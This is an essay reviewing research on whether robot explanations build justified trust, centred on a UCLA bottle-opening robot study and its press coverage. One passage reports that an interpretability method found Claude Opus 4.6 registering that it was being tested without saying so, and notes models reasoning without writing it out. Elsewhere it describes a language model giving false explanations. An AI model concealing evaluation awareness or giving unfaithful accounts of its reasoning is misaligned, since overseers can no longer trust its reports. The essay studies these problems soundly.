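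The overall figures don't establish such a split. The planner and the haptic model did not differ significantly in success, and the symbolic and haptic displays did not differ significantly in trust. The combination ranked first in both success and trust, although its lead over the symbolic display in trust was negligible. Taken at face value, these rankings suggest that a team could use the same design for performance and trust.

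Some results do support the claim. On the pinch-twist bottle, the hardest of the five, the haptic model succeeded more often than the planner. Adding touch also seems to have improved the robot's performance much more than it improved people's trust. It significantly raised the planner's success rate, but adding the force display to the action steps raised the average trust rating by only 0.7 points. If the true difference in trust is that small, touch improves performance but does little for trust, which is the kind of case Edmonds and colleagues had in mind.

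The pinch-twist result has no significance test, and the example sequences from the human experiment consist of pushes and twists, so the students probably watched a different bottle. The 0.7-point gain is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 10, so the force display could contribute almost as much as the combined explanation's whole advantage over the baseline.

The robot tests also switched the planner and the haptic model on and off, while the human experiment changed only the displays, which makes their results harder to compare. The coloured gripper, which pictures the force readings, is only one way to show what the haptic model does. A caption such as "the cap feels locked, so push" would draw on the same model and might earn more trust. The gripper display's weak result therefore doesn't show that explanations based on the haptic model earn little trust.

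### What the press reported

The text group's average trust rating was 70.1, lower than the 71.7 given by the group with no explanation, although the difference is not significant. UCLA Samueli's press release wrongly states that the group with no explanation gave the lowest ratings. It also misdescribes the trust question, saying that students rated how far they trusted that the robot performed the task by itself, when they rated its ability to open a bottle.

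The release also wrongly states that the students who predicted the robot's actions accurately trusted it most. The paper compares group averages and reports no correlation between individual students' trust ratings and their prediction scores. Even the group averages don't fully fit the claim, because the text group predicted the robot's actions better than the haptic group but trusted it less, though neither difference is significant.

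Grossman called the written word the worst at fostering trust. The written summary did have the lowest average rating, but its ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of students who saw no explanation, so the result does not show that the summary lowered trust. Each student saw only one kind of explanation, or none, and was never asked to choose between them. The Smithsonian magazine headline nevertheless said that people "prefer" robots that explain themselves, and Edmonds and Yixin Zhu wrote in the article that people prefer step-by-step explanations.

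Connellan's Cosmos magazine article, *Need a hand with that?*, changed the claim about performance and trust the most. Connellan reported that the explanations that best foster trust aren't necessarily the best at "passing on the method for performing the task". Edmonds and colleagues were writing about what helps the robot open bottles, and did not test whether its explanations could teach a person to open one.

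## Whether explanation is a sound basis for trust

In a 2020 article for Smithsonian magazine, Edmonds and Yixin Zhu concluded from the bottle study that a team that works only on performance may build a robot that explains itself badly, so "both goals need to be a priority from the start". They wrote that robots need people's trust to become part of daily life, and that the right explanations can foster it. They left the harder step from "I trust the robot to do X" to "I trust the robot" for later research.

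This is hard to fault as engineering advice, but it justifies basing trust on explanation only if explanations raise trust, they are faithful (they report what actually produced the behaviour), and the added trust is calibrated (it matches how reliable the robot is). An explanation that raises trust without being faithful, or that raises it equally for reliable and unreliable robots, does more to persuade people than to help them judge the robot.

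### Whether explanations raise trust

People seem to trust explainable systems slightly more on average. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22) between how explainable a system was and how far people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation also doesn't establish that the explanations produced the trust, since people who like a system may rate both it and its explanations highly.

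A small study of a robot guide dog shows how strong that effect could be. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, had a four-legged robot lead 12 people along a hallway while a language model described obstacles and turns in phrases of up to eight words. Two participants were blind or visually impaired and ten wore eye masks. Their trust in the robot correlated with their satisfaction with its explanations at 0.95, so high that the two questionnaires may have captured one general impression of the robot. Every trial included explanations, so the study could compare versions of them but can't show whether explaining raised trust. People gave the highest trust ratings when the robot mentioned both obstacles and its planned route at a moderate pace, but these ratings were not significantly higher than those for a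 more talkative version after correction for multiple comparisons.

Experiments that include a condition without explanations give better evidence, but their results conflict. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) found a small gain in trust in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*. They asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker, starting from settings that an AI system recommended. Each person cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one, in the form of a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. Total scores on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the three formats did not differ significantly.

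That gain is hard to interpret. The eggs cooked with explanations always came second, so practice could account for some of the increase. The explanations also told people which settings to change and within what range, and the share of perfectly cooked eggs rose from 29% to 54%. People may have trusted the system more because it helped them succeed. The lack of a difference between formats doesn't contradict the UCLA result, because all three formats gave the same information, while the displays in the bottle study gave different information.

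Explanations may matter more after something has gone wrong. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting game in which 38 people searched a burning building with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help. Half saw only the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Trust on a ten-point scale fell in both groups from about 8 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the game it had recovered to 7.9 in the group given the reason and to 6.2 in the other (P = 0.026).

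A longer questionnaire that players answered before and after the game gives less support. Scores fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it. Webb and colleagues point out that only the second drop was significant, but the two are almost the same size. Telling a teammate "I'm busy" during a fire is also curt, so politeness may account for some of the difference.

In that game the benefit of an explanation grew over time, while Rosenthal and Carter found that the effect of explanations on how people supervised a robot faded after several trials. The two studies measured different things. Explaining a single refusal can change how a person sees the robot's motives, but a general explanation of its behavior becomes redundant once the person has watched it for a while.

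Other experiments found no gain. Among these, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested the explanations most like UCLA's symbolic one, because software derived them from a tree of the system's goals and plans. (BDI agents choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions.) Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, which cover only why the system did one thing instead of a particular alternative, and a third received none.

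Neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were significantly less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who read nothing. But contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. In one example, the full explanation of why an agent fetched its own staff card lists six factors, while the contrastive explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card lists two.

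*Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a home healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory, also reports that changing the robot's transparency and sociability made no significant difference to any of five trust scales. People's ratings of the robot's transparency did not differ either, so they may not have noticed the change.

These mixed results most plausibly mean that an explanation helps when it gives the person information they need and can't see, such as which setting to adjust or why a teammate is missing. The action steps in the bottle study fit this reading because they included a push that was hard to spot on video. But the force display also showed the push, and its effect on trust was unclear.

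### Whether the explanations are faithful

The UCLA robot's live displays were a fairly sound basis for trust because they came directly from its planner and force sensors, though they didn't show why it chose one action over another. The accuracy of the text summary depended on the researchers who wrote it.

The experiment could not show whether faithfulness made any difference to trust, because no group saw an unfaithful explanation. If the researchers had typed the same list of steps by hand, the students would have seen the same screen and presumably given the same ratings. The firefighting game has the same limitation. In both conditions the robot really was helping someone evacuate, but the player couldn't see this, so the message would probably have restored just as much trust if the robot had been standing idle.

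Researchers on human-robot interaction have rarely checked whether a robot's explanations match its internal reasoning. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed eight studies of robots and people reasoning about each other's minds, including a later one by Yixin Zhu and his co-authors, and found that none had examined this. The gap is real, even though the review's checklist is crude in places (it counts a study as reproducible if it had at least 100 participants).

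Language models make the problem more serious. The UCLA planner selected an action and the display showed that selection, so the two could hardly differ. A language model generates new text for its explanation, and that text can be plausible but false. In the guide-dog study, the language model turned a list of obstacles and the planned route into a sentence, much as the UCLA researchers wrote their summary from the action plan. It did not steer the robot. Young and colleagues report that its sentences sometimes included a turn that wasn't there.

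A model's account of its own reasoning can also be incomplete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Someone who reads such a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more of what produced the answer.

One response is to derive the explanation from the model's internal activity instead of its own statements. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. One copy turns a snapshot of the original model's activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers closely match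 the originals. The UCLA robot's autoencoder works on the same principle but compresses hand data into eight numbers instead of words.

The method found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but didn't mention it, and the team corroborated such findings by independent means. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Lindsey nevertheless argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy direct monitoring of models' internal activity as they leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

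### Whether the added trust is calibrated

Every group in the bottle study watched the same robot, so differences in reliability can't explain why average trust ratings ranged from 70 to 83. Some explanations made people's view of the robot either more accurate or less accurate, and the study had no benchmark for telling which.

The answer depends on how the students read the ambiguous question about the robot's "ability". If they were rating its chances on the next attempt, every group trusted it too much, since a fair answer was about 50, and the action steps made the error worse. If they were rating whether it could open a bottle at all, the action steps brought them closer to the right answer. The team knew how often the robot had opened each bottle in its own tests, and could have asked the students to estimate that figure.

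A defender of the study can point to the prediction test, in which students who saw the action steps predicted the robot's next actions better than the baseline group did. Their higher trust therefore came with some understanding and was not just a response to a more impressive screen.

This is a fair reply, but predicting the next step is different from predicting failure. The students made their predictions on a successful attempt. A viewer who has learned that a twist follows a push will expect the twist whether or not the push has released the lock. To predict that the bottle will stay shut, the viewer needs to know whether the robot pushed hard enough, and only the force display showed that. So although the force display's effect on trust was less certain, it might be more useful for calibrating trust, a possibility nobody tested.

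A better experiment would use two robots, one that opens the bottle in, say, nine attempts out of ten and one that manages three. Half the viewers of each robot would see an explanation. If the explanation raises trust by ten points for both robots, it is persuasive but uninformative. If it raises trust in the good robot and lowers trust in the bad one, it helps people tell them apart. Showing another group a plausible but invented list of steps would test whether it matters that the explanation is faithful to what the robot did.

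Viewers could also bet on each attempt instead of only rating their trust. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) used this method with a robot trying to put a water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet on whether the robot would succeed, and they lost two dollars from their payout each time they bet on success and it failed. Betting would give viewers something to lose, which the UCLA students did not have, and researchers could compare the bets directly with the robot's performance.

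Such an experiment would need to be much larger than the UCLA study. If ratings varied as widely as they did there, the researchers would need nearly 100 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the gap between the good and the bad robot.

### What research on over-reliance suggests

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this standard, an explanation is useful only if it helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

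Explanations often fail to make people's trust match a system's accuracy. In an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* also describes under-reliance, in which people hesitated to accept a model's predictions despite explanations, even when the model was far more accurate than humans.

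People can also misjudge advice that comes without any explanation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where a model's confidence was low. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right and by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. An explanation would therefore have to give people a way to notice errors, which a bare answer lacks.

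Some explanations appear to help people judge whether to trust an AI system. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped people recognise that a system was unreliable, and notes that people are more likely to question a decision when a visual and a written explanation conflict. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that explanations stop people from blindly accepting advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This may account for much of the disagreement about whether explanations help.

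By that standard, the symbolic explanation of the bottle robot is weak. A viewer can check that the robot pushed when the display listed a push, but not whether the push worked. A force display with a line marking the pressure needed to release the lock would make that easy to check. Such a display might lower trust ratings when the robot is about to fail, which would be an improvement.

In the guide-dog study, both participants who were blind or visually impaired trusted the robot partly because its comments were so definite, and one said it "wasn't guessing". But the system could give wrong directions, and some participants had minor collisions with walls and support beams because its object detector missed them. People who can't see the hallway are the least able to check what the robot tells them, so a confident tone does little to make up for errors.

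### Robots that also learn what the user wants

Yixin Zhu, Edmonds, Lu and Song-Chun Zhu returned to explanation in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a study of robots that both explain themselves and infer what a person wants. The study used a computer game in which a human commander directs three robot scouts across an unknown map of 400 squares. The scouts have to find a safe path while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the commander knows how much each goal matters, expressed as percentages that add up to 100.

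In each round, every scout proposes a move and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts use these decisions to update their estimate of the percentages. They assume that the commander tends to accept proposals that fit the true percentages. They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them, so they consider why the commander chose this combination of acceptances and rejections over others.

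The experiment had 135 participants in three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposals. The second also saw a brief reason for each, such as that a route was among the best for saving time. The third saw the brief reason and a fuller account of the benefits, the drawbacks and the scouts' current estimate of the commander's priorities. The scouts used the same decision process in every group.

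To measure how well the scouts had ranked the commander's goals, Yuan and colleagues used a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means that the scouts put about 60% of pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.5 means about 75%. Both groups that received explanations did significantly better than the group without them, but the difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. Since the scouts' software was the same in every group, the improvement must have come from the people, who gave more informative feedback when they understood the proposals.

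The explanations also helped people understand the scouts. By the end of the game, participants with full explanations estimated the scouts' priorities most accurately, followed by those with brief ones. Participants who saw only proposals did not improve.

But trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants reported how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game was too short for better alignment to change how people saw the scouts socially. They also note that the scouts always reached their destination, so people may have trusted them with or without an explanation. The bottle robot, by contrast, failed in one of the two videos each student saw before rating it.

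The result weakens the case for explanation as a general way to raise trust, but it suggests a better reason for robots to explain themselves. The students in the bottle study could only watch, whereas people in the scout game used the explanations to correct the robots, which improved the robots' estimates of what those people wanted. That benefit doesn't depend on anyone reporting more trust. It is also closer to what "I trust the robot" would require, since a person who relies on a robot for many tasks needs to know whether it is pursuing the right goals as well as whether it can open a bottle.

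Bauer and colleagues' concern about faithfulness still applies. The scouts' explanations drew on their actual estimates of the commander's values, but the system also adjusted what it displayed according to how satisfied the person had been with earlier explanations. Relying on satisfaction is risky because people may prefer a reassuring explanation to one that reveals a mistake.

For future work, Yuan and colleagues proposed increasing trust by letting users ask counterfactual questions about what the robots would do in different circumstances. Such questions could also help users calibrate their trust. Someone watching the bottle robot could ask what it would do if the cap turned but did not come off, and then see whether it did that.
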